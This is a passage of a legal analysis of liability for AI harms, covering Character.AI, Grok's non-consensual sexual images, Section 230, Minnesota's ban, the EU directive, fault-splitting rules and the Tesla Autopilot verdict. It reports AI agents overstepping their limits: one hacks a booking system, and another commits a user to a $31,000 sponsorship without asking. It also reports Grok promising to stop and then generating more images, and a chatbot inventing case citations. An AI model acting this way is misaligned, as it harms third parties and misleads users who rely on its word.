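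Character.AI argued that it provided a service, not a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its defects rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". Some of Garcia's complaints concerned what the characters had written, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design. It didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or filter out indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stammering.

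Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats *Garcia* as extending the reasoning of the social media cases to a generative AI chatbot. But the line between design and ideas is harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft. Conway counted the lack of a filter for indecent content as a design defect, although the filter's only purpose would have been to block certain expressions. By the same reasoning, almost any harmful answer could support a design claim, because the plaintiff can always say the company should have built a filter to block it.

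That could tempt people defamed by a chatbot to sue under products liability. Mark Walters, for example, might have called ChatGPT a defective product to try to avoid proving that OpenAI was at fault. Courts would probably resist this. In 1988, the US Supreme Court held that a public figure could not avoid the actual malice rule by suing over a parody for emotional distress instead of defamation. The same logic should apply when a false statement harms the plaintiff through what readers come to believe about them.

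The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she said the defendants had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" (large language model) were speech. They had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without showing why the comparison held. She was also influenced by Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in a 2024 social media case that a company that leaves decisions to an AI model may not be making an expressive choice of its own.

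Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, so she could have changed her mind after seeing evidence. Her reasoning is also open to the objection that people can have a right to read something even if nobody meant to say it. A chatbot's explanation of a tax law, for example, may be as useful to a voter as a pamphlet.

Google remained in the case partly as an alleged component maker. Garcia claimed that Character.AI's model began at Google and that Google supplied the computing power the app depended on. Conway found these allegations sufficient at this stage. A ruling like this can strengthen deterrence when the company that sells the app has much less money than the company behind its technology.

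The January 2026 settlement also covered several other families who had sued, and the parties did not disclose its terms. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's distinction between design and ideas. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this one might offer plaintiffs "false hope". The settlement did not resolve whether they do, but it shows that the companies preferred paying to going to trial.

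In a similar case about social media, a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their apps and failed to warn of the dangers. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a young woman who said she became addicted to the apps as a child. The judge had told jurors not to blame the companies for what other people had posted, so they had to focus on features such as endless scrolling.

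Two parts of that case could help people suing AI companies. First, the jury found that a design caused psychological harm even though the harmful experience also involved a great deal of content. Second, the plaintiff won on negligence, years after the judge had ruled out strict products liability. A plaintiff with evidence that the company was careless may therefore be able to challenge a design even in a court that refuses to call software a product.

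### Grok and the people it undressed

The largest known case of AI impersonation involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. A user could reply to someone's photo, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. In December 2025, xAI opened image generation to all X users, and many asked Grok to undress women and children. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026) reports that xAI restricted the feature again on January 8.

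Grok is usually estimated to have made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including roughly 23,000 of children. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes a federal court order that cites these figures from a study submitted to Minnesota's legislature. They match an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group with a long-running conflict with X. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok had posted and scaled up the results.

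A sample that large is enough to establish that sexualized images were very common. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on about 100 sampled images. The group also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, and it didn't examine the users' requests. The estimate therefore doesn't show how many of the 3 million images depicted real people who had not agreed to them. Even if only one in ten did, that would be 300,000 images.

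### The lawsuits by victims

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on January 15, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok turned real photos of her, some from her childhood, into sexual images that circulated on X. She says she asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed. Grok replied that it would stop, but her complaint says it produced many more. The complaint also says X cut off her account's income.

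One of her claims is that Grok is a defective product. Baldocchi (2026), in *Defective by Design?*, sees this claim as a possible new way to sue companies that offer generative AI, because earlier victims could usually sue only the individuals who made the deepfakes.

Nearly a year later, the dispute is still largely about where St. Clair can sue. X's terms of service require lawsuits to be filed in certain Texas courts, and xAI sued her there for filing in New York. The New York judge refused her request for an emergency order (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal*, 2026). In July the judge refused to delay the case's transfer to Texas while she asked an appeals court to stop it (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). In August, xAI was still arguing that its suit against her should proceed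 (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

Four people suing xAI in California have done better so far. Three are X users who say Grok altered photos they posted in the first days of January. One, identified as Ohio Doe, says Grok posted at least six altered pictures of her in two days. The fourth says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor. They want to represent everyone in a similar position.

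In July, Judge Casey Pitts, who is also hearing Andrew Forrest's case against Meta, let the plaintiffs remain anonymous because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). On September 28, he declined to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). He has not yet decided whether Grok is a defective product. Another proposed class action, filed in California in August, alleges that xAI also used Grok's abusive images to train the model further.

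Both of Pitts's decisions matter for deterrence because few people would sue over a sexual deepfake under their own names, and a victim in Ohio may give up if she has to hire lawyers in Texas. xAI argued that the three X users had accepted its terms by clicking a "Got it" button and continuing to use the site. That argument cannot easily apply to the fourth plaintiff, who isn't alleged to use X. People who never agreed to any terms have an advantage here, but Grok can most easily reach the photos of people who post them on X.

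xAI maintains that the users are to blame. It sued one of them in July, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports. The company can identify abusive users more easily than victims can because it has their requests and account details. It says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts over child exploitation images and made reports that led to at least 244 arrests. That is one arrest for every 214 suspended accounts, so most users had little reason to expect serious consequences.

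### Whether Grok's design was defective

Under New York's test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its usefulness. St. Clair would probably propose an alternative version of Grok that refuses to generate images undressing real people.

Suppose that 300,000 of Grok's 4.6 million images showed real people sexually without their consent. A filter that stopped 90% of those and wrongly blocked 2% of the rest would have prevented 270,000 abusive images, but also 86,000 harmless ones. Someone who can't get an edited holiday photo loses very little, while a sexual image of a real person can harm her for years. With these invented error rates, the filter is easily worth having. To rebut this, xAI would need to show that a filter would block far more harmless requests than assumed here, or that users would get around it.

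Other companies' products could be evidence that a safer design was feasible. Virginia's lawsuit accuses xAI of removing safeguards that were standard in the industry. The January restrictions are harder to use as evidence because they came after the harm, but courts can allow evidence of later changes if a company disputes that the safer design was feasible.

The company could also argue that users misused Grok. Manufacturers usually remain responsible for misuse they could have foreseen, and this misuse was happening publicly on the company's own website. It became even easier to foresee after the first complaints, so a person whose image Grok altered on January 5 may have a stronger case than someone whose image it altered on December 26.

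Proving injury may be harder than proving a defect. American products liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage. St. Clair's distress may be severe, but courts haven't settled whether distress over a deepfake is enough by itself. The Los Angeles verdict helps somewhat because it involved psychological harm, though the plaintiff there won on negligence.

### The suits by Virginia and Oregon

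On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the renamed xAI, which SpaceX absorbed in February. Both states say the companies misled people about their safeguards. Because they are suing under consumer protection statutes, neither has to prove that Grok was a defective product. Virginia also alleges that executives deliberately weakened the safeguards to attract users to Grok's "spicy mode". Virginia wrote in its complaint that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

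The company replied that sexual images of children and explicit images of real people without their consent have no place on its services. It said the people who made such images were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it promptly tightened its protections (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

The penalties will depend on how the courts count violations. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the maximum for a willful violation as $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The Virginia Attorney General's Office says that the companies misled millions of Virginians with X accounts. Virginia's maximum would total $2.5 billion if a court counted one violation for each of a million account holders, but only $25,000, a negligible sum for SpaceX, if it counted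 ten misleading statements.

Claims about misleading promises could also lead a company to promise less without making its product any safer. Oregon avoids this problem with a second theory, that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable practice. This is close to a design-defect claim, except that the state doesn't need an injured plaintiff.

### Section 230 and images the system makes

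Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and the argument against protecting xAI is that Grok made the pictures. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it, so xAI could lose protection even if the user was also responsible. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it doesn't cover what chatbots produce.

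Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, has made the opposing case. GZERO Media quotes her as arguing that the output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide". On this view, a user who uploads a photo and types "remove her clothes" has provided the illegal part, and Grok is just a tool that carries out the instruction.

AI companies could also argue that a model only remixes information that other people wrote or photographed. The Daily Journal responds that this argument should fail when the harmful information did not exist before the model produced it. People, too, speak by rearranging words they have heard, and they can still be liable for defamation.

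The case against Section 230 protection is stronger for Grok's images. The user supplies a photo of a clothed woman and a three-word request, so xAI's model creates nearly everything harmful in the resulting picture. Another company's model may refuse the same request. Section 230 would help X more if a user downloaded the picture and reposted it, because X would then be hosting something a user had uploaded.

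No court appears to have ruled on Section 230 in the Grok cases. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) described the statute's application to generative AI output as unsettled in the courts. The closest precedent is *Bouck v. Meta*, in which Meta's AI allegedly wrote part of a fraudulent advertisement. But it was an early ruling by one trial judge, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that it doesn't bind other courts. Another judge in the same district held in 2024 that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts, but moderating posts is much less similar to creating a picture. *Garcia* offers no guidance on this question because Character.AI did not base its defense on Section 230.

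Plaintiffs can also try to avoid the statute by suing over a product's design instead of a particular image. The highest court in Massachusetts has allowed this kind of claim against Instagram, although Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* notes that many other courts disagree. This would be a useful second argument for Grok's victims if a judge decided that users were the real authors of the images.

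### Minnesota's ban

These questions matter less in Minnesota, which since August 1, 2026, has banned websites and apps that let users create sexualized images of people without their consent. A company can owe up to $500,000 for each violation. Unlike Tennessee's rule for toolmakers, the ban can apply to a general chatbot with many innocent uses, and the state doesn't have to prove that a design was defective.

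Minnesota's maximum is close to the $400,000 award that the voice-cloning company needed to face when only 5% of its victims won damages. A penalty that large would make sense if the state caught about one violation in 20, but the state may be able to count nearly all of them from the company's own records. xAI calculates that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026).

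With that much at stake, a company might refuse to edit any picture of a person, or stop offering its image tools in Minnesota. In July, xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it violates the First Amendment and could cover shirtless men, ordinary swimwear and satire, such as a picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. The Trump administration supported xAI, and some free speech groups also thought the wording went too far. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) agrees that the law has real problems.

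Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law in late July and again on September 4. In the second order, he found that xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued, and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". He thought Minnesota could reasonably conclude that punishing users after an image had spread was not enough. He left the First Amendment question for later, so a court could still strike the law down.

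If Minnesota's law survives, it will give companies a much clearer reason to act than products liability does, because it plainly requires them to stop the images. A developer reading *Garcia* can't be sure whether a court would call its image generator a product, its missing filter a defect or a victim's distress an injury.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has settled the first of those uncertainties by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly includes software, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online, and it also covers AI systems. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Member states must write the rules into their own laws.

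Liability is strict. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A company can also be liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. AI developers therefore have a reason to keep monitoring their systems after the sale.

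The directive also makes defects easier to prove:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the plaintiff has presented a plausible claim. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
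- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the plaintiff may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The presumptions are a good response to the difficulty of seeing inside an AI model, and they make keeping poor records less advantageous. But in most countries the company can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defense weakens Weil's argument that strict liability rewards developers for discovering new safety methods.

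European law also distinguishes between a product and the ideas it contains. An Austrian newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021, the EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also says that information is not a product. Judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is information, like the column, or a malfunction of the software that produced it.

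The directive's biggest limit for victims of impersonation is the list of losses it covers. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. Personal injury includes medically recognized psychological harm. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes.

The directive therefore doesn't cover reputational or purely financial harm on its own. A European who lost $9,000 to a cloned voice couldn't use it to recover the money from the toolmaker. Wolf River couldn't use it to recover for canceled contracts, nor could Hugging Face use it to recover the cost of responding to a break-in. A woman depicted nude by an image generator would have a claim if she developed depression or another recognized condition, but not for humiliation alone. If she had a claim, national law would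 determine whether she could also recover for the suffering her illness caused.

Other laws still apply to the excluded losses. The Munich publisher used German law to stop Google's false statements, and a deepfake victim may be able to claim compensation for distress under European data protection law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, including some that the product rules don't cover. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

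## How liability is divided among developers, deployers and users

When several parties are responsible for one injury, a court has to decide how much each owes. The division affects deterrence because a developer that expects to pay half of a loss has less reason to prevent it than one that expects to pay all of it. States have different rules for dividing losses, and the differences matter most when one party has no money.

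### Dividing a $1 million loss

Suppose a business offers its customers an AI agent built on another company's model. A customer gives the agent a careless instruction, and the agent causes a stranger to lose $1 million. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the model's developer, 30% to the business that deployed it and 20% to the customer, who has no assets or insurance.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The victim collects $500,000 from the developer and $300,000 from the deployer, and bears the remaining $200,000 loss.

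Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $1 million from either company. The company that pays can then seek contribution, which is reimbursement from the others for their shares. If the developer pays the victim, it gets $300,000 back from the deployer and nothing from the customer, so it bears $700,000 of the loss. If the deployer pays the victim, it bears $500,000. Some states avoid this arbitrary result by splitting the customer's share between the two companies in proportion to their fault, which here is five to three.

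The companies can also move the cost by contract. If the deployer has promised to cover the developer's losses from claims by outsiders (an indemnity clause), the developer can pass its whole share on to the deployer.

| Rule | Victim collects | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several, victim collects from developer | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
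| Joint and several, victim collects from deployer | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, companies split the customer's share | $1,000,000 | $625,000 | $375,000 | $0 |
| Several liability, deployer indemnifies developer | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several, deployer indemnifies developer | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If the deployer can't afford to indemnify the developer, the developer still has to pay the victim. The indemnity therefore protects the developer only up to the value of the deployer's assets and insurance.

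Suppose the developer could have prevented the loss by spending $600,000. Under several liability, it would save only $500,000, so it would not spend the money. If the companies had to split the customer's share, it would save $625,000 and take the precaution. With the indemnity, it would save nothing. A deployer that understood the risk could offer to pay for the precaution, since that would cost less than the liability. But a small business usually can't inspect a developer's model or negotiate how the developer trains it.

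California combines the rules by making defendants generally jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for noneconomic ones, such as distress. If $600,000 of the stranger's loss were distress, the stranger would collect all of the other $400,000 and 80% of the distress damages, or $880,000 in total. The combination is worse for someone humiliated by a deepfake, whose loss may be almost entirely distress, than for a company that had to repair its servers.

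The rules matter even more when one of the parties meant to cause harm. A jury might assign 90% of the fault for the mother's $9,000 loss to the scammer who used a cloned voice and 10% to the company that made the cloning tool. Under pure several liability, she would collect $900 from the company. States disagree about whether a careless company can reduce its share by blaming a deliberate wrongdoer. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the company would also pay the wrongdoer's share if its fault was failing to protect the victim from that specific risk. That rule is better for deterrence because otherwise a company would pay least for the most obvious danger of its product.

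### The Tesla verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, turned on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed the driver, as it had in earlier cases. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, that strategy worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, but the plaintiff there was a driver who had been drinking, while Benavides and Angulo were bystanders.

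In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries, according to Expert Institute. Tesla owed only its 33% of that $129 million, or $42.57 million. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant, so the plaintiffs bear his $86.43 million share, less whatever he paid them in the settlement.

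The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages punish a particular defendant, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them. Tesla's total liability, about $243 million, was nearly twice the full compensatory damages. The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Without punitive damages, Tesla would have owed about $43 million, less than the settlement offer.

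In an August 2025 motion, Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash because he was overriding the car's cruise control with his foot on the accelerator. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed.

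Much of the appeal depends on apportionment. Tesla says that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages after those are reduced for McGee's fault, which would allow about $128 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it would be $387 million, and the punitive award would stand. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits the punitive damages to its own share of the compensatory damages. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026)), and no decision has been reported.

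The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed by business groups, makes the main policy argument against the Tesla verdict. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The brief argues that these features were not standard in 2019, and that a manufacturer punished for leaving them out may stop offering driver assistance. It adds that more sensitive braking could cause crashes when a car stops for something that isn't there.

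The argument about braking is good, but it doesn't apply to restricting where Autopilot works. Tesla's manual told drivers not to use it on city streets, so the company already knew that some roads were unsuitable. Causation is the harder question, because a driver determined to find his phone might have crashed without Autopilot too. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) says that an appeals court may reduce or reverse the award, but that the verdict should warn Tesla that juries may not accept blaming the driver.

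Like Tesla, AI companies argue that users are at fault, and xAI has sued one. The Tesla jury agreed that the user was mostly at fault but still made the company pay. If the punitive award survives, developers can't assume that a user's recklessness will keep their own damages small. Otherwise, Tesla will pay only a third of the loss, because several liability limits what it owes to its share of the fault.

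### What companies' terms of service change

AI companies also try to limit their liability to users by contract. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI offered its services "as is", without promising that they would be accurate. It capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past 12 months, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Users agreed to private arbitration for most disputes unless they opted out within 30 days. Anthropic's consumer terms that year had a similar cap but sent disputes to court.

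Arbitration can weaken deterrence even when the customer wins. No jury hears the case, and because the result sets no precedent and often stays private, other customers and companies may learn nothing from it.

OpenAI's terms required business users to indemnify it against outsiders' claims arising from their use of its services. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to protect paying business customers against certain intellectual property claims. That protection would help a company accused of publishing text that infringed a copyright, but probably not one whose agent defamed someone or broke into a server.

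Courts don't always enforce contract terms that limit a company's liability. California law, for example, doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or deliberate injuries. But a customer who challenges a clause has to pay to litigate whether it is enforceable before litigating what the AI system did.

Strangers have a large advantage because a developer can't use its agreement with a customer to limit what it owes people who never agreed to it. Courts once often refused to let injured people sue a manufacturer unless they had a contract with it, but tort duties no longer depend on a contract. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a man sue Buick after a faulty wheel made his car collapse, although he had bought the car from a dealer.

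According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz similarly warns that agreements between vendors and the businesses that use their agents "do not bind consumers or regulators." The firm adds that courts may look at who really designed or controlled the agent.

The contract between the two companies can still determine which of them bears the cost. Suppose the deployer in the $1 million case pays the victim in full and then asks the developer for its $500,000 share. If the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of $50,000, and the court enforces the limit, the deployer bears the other $950,000. The victim is unaffected, but the developer, which could have fixed the model for every customer, pays only $50,000. Such limits probably weaken developers' incentives more than consumer arbitration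 clauses do, at least for harm to third parties.

### What AB 316 leaves open

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. None of the three parties in the example can use this defense, so a company can't attribute part of the loss to the software, which can't pay damages.

PYMNTS summarizes the law as barring the argument that the AI itself caused the harm, which makes the law sound stronger than it is. The developer can still argue that the deployer removed an approval step, that the customer gave a dangerous instruction, or that the victim would have suffered the same loss anyway. It can also ask the jury to assign the others a larger percentage of responsibility. The law does not set the percentages or specify who covers a missing share.

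A defendant might also recast the autonomy defense as a claim about foreseeability. In California, the man whose agent hacked a fitness studio's booking system couldn't defend himself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but he could say that he had asked only for a place in a class and had no reason to expect a break-in. A developer could also claim that no careful company would have predicted the agent's method. Judges will have to distinguish this permitted argument from the prohibited one. The foreseeability argument should become less persuasive as companies disclose more incidents.

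### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model for anyone to download and run. They often don't know who is using it, can't monitor what it does, and can't take back copies already downloaded. Their licenses usually disclaim warranties. Meta's Llama license also requires users to indemnify Meta against third parties' claims, but Meta can't collect from an anonymous user with no assets.

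Suppose an unidentified user removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and uses it to do $1 million of damage to a stranger's computers. The jury assigns 80% of the fault to the user and 20% to the developer. Under several liability, the victim collects only $200,000, from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the developer owes the full $1 million. The choice of rule matters much more here than when two solvent companies share most of the fault.

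Developers of open models can reasonably object to paying the full damages. They may earn nothing from a download, and many users do valuable work with the model. A company that could owe the full damages for one criminal's acts might stop publishing models. The developer could also argue that the user's changes, rather than its own design, caused the harm.

Publication is a developer's last chance to prevent misuse of an open model. The practice of removing safeguards from these models is well known, so a developer can't easily call it unforeseeable. A sensible negligence claim would focus on whether the developer should have published the model, given what its tests had shown and how much the model added to what criminals could already get elsewhere. The victim would still have to prove which model the attacker used.

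Many people use open models through companies that run them and sell access. These companies have customer accounts and can monitor or cut off users, so courts could treat them much like any other deployer. The hardest cases would then involve models that people run on their own machines.

### Dividing fault by control, authorization and reliance

Juries get little guidance on how to assign percentages of fault. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that juries use the record of prompts, messages and actions to examine how the human and the AI system worked together.

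One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, and after the organizers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Yao would have a court check whether Heyneman had set a goal, whether the sponsorship was a means to it, whether he had allowed the agent to spend that much, and whether the agent asked before making such a serious commitment. Heyneman had chosen the goal but not the means, which Yao compares to hiring an independent contractor. The client is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. Responsibility would fall mainly on the company that let the agent make large commitments without asking.

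If an AI agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it, Yao would release the user from all liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. If the user controls each step, ordinary products liability applies. When a person follows an AI system's advice, liability depends on whether relying on it was reasonable. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would blame the lawyers if the system had told them to verify its citations, but might make the developer share the loss if the system had presented the citations as real cases it had found.

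The framework gives a plausible answer for the fitness class. The man wanted a place and the agent hacked to get it, so he would owe little unless he had approved the hacking or knowingly let the agent use any means. But the comparison with a contractor is incomplete, because when the client isn't liable, the victim can sue a human contractor but can't sue software. That alone doesn't mean the developer should be liable instead. The plaintiff still has to prove that the developer was careless or that the design was defective.

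Yao's approach could also reward inattentive users. Someone who gives an agent a vague instruction and leaves it unsupervised has less control than someone who supervises each step, and so may bear less liability. Yao would increase the liability of a user who knowingly granted broad authority, but many users will never think about what authority they are granting. Courts should probably treat failing to supervise a powerful agent as a possible fault in itself.

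Yao proposes a standard of care for developers under which an agent should get confirmation before risky actions, show how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that would reveal tampering. A court can tell fairly easily whether an agent has these features, but it is less certain whether they work. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to approving everything.

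The company most likely to be sued also controls most of the records. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or selective. The Tesla case suggests why this is necessary. According to Electrek, Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025. The company had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it.

### Dividing fault by how the system operated

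Yao focuses on the interactions between the user and the agent. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, instead look for human fault in how the AI system was set up to operate. They would use the system's goals as evidence of its makers' intent, its predictions as evidence of what the makers could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how careful the makers were. They would then map how each person, company and AI system contributed to the harm.

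An agent's training goal, logs and original safeguards could help divide liability between the developer and the deployer. Suppose a business adjusts a model to win as many new subscribers as possible, and the resulting agent deceives people. The goal suggests that the business is responsible. If the business also ignored warnings about deception in the system's logs, it should bear a larger share of the liability. If the original model had weak safeguards that any business would have had trouble fixing, the developer should bear more.

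Internal risk assessments are already common evidence in products liability cases, so using a system's warnings as evidence would not be a radical change. Mukherjee and Chang go further and suggest that a developer should be charged with knowing the risks described in its training data. Training data drawn from much of the internet describes almost every danger. Under this rule, nearly every harm would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer help a jury distinguish a careful company from a careless one.

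Warnings in logs are better evidence, but relying on them gives companies a reason to build systems that produce fewer warnings. Mukherjee and Chang partly answer this problem with *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case in which tugboats without radios missed storm warnings. Learned Hand held that the owners could be negligent even though most of the industry did without radios. A court could likewise fault a developer for not installing a monitor, but it would then need evidence of what the monitor would have caught, which is harder to get than an existing log.

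Mukherjee and Chang also say that courts are beginning to adopt this kind of analysis, citing *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge in that case treated the app's design as a possible source of liability, but she was ruling on a motion to dismiss and did not divide fault.

Under either proposal, jurors would still have to decide whether to assign the developer 50% or 30% of the liability. But they would have better reasons for choosing one party over another, which could make results more predictable. Both proposals would do little for the victim of a downloaded model, because the user holds the logs and may have deleted them. A plaintiff's expert could still test the published model's safeguards if someone knew which version the user had run.

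### Bills that would change the division

Legislators have proposed shifting liability both toward developers and away from them. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly when they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, making it harder for a developer to leave a deployer with $950,000 of a $1 million loss. The bill has not become law. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (February 2026) described a Senate bill of this kind as still a proposal.

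The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would cover the harm to Hugging Face more directly than any existing doctrine. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes the bill as a discussion draft with one Republican backer and notes that most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and where it fails. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. The bill has not become law.

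The RISE Act resembles Yao's treatment of lawyers who ignore a warning, but it is much less flexible. If a jury found a developer and a doctor equally responsible for a patient's $1 million injury, Yao's approach would let it divide the loss between them. Under the bill, a developer that met the conditions would pay nothing, and the patient would have to collect from the doctor. Doctors would have a strong reason to check the system's output. The developer would have a reason to disclose known defects but less reason to fix them.

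Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026 with OpenAI's support, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for certain catastrophes, such as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill does not appear to have passed.

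Under the bill, a company that was merely careless could therefore owe damages for injuring ten people but not for injuring a thousand. Supporters can argue that a clear legal shield encourages companies to publish safety plans, but publishing a plan costs far less than preventing a catastrophe. Limited assets already protect developers from paying for the largest catastrophes, so the bill would reduce deterrence where it already appears lowest in the economic model.

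After the Tesla verdict, Florida considered a state senate bill that would have restricted the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reports that the bill died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor could file it again.

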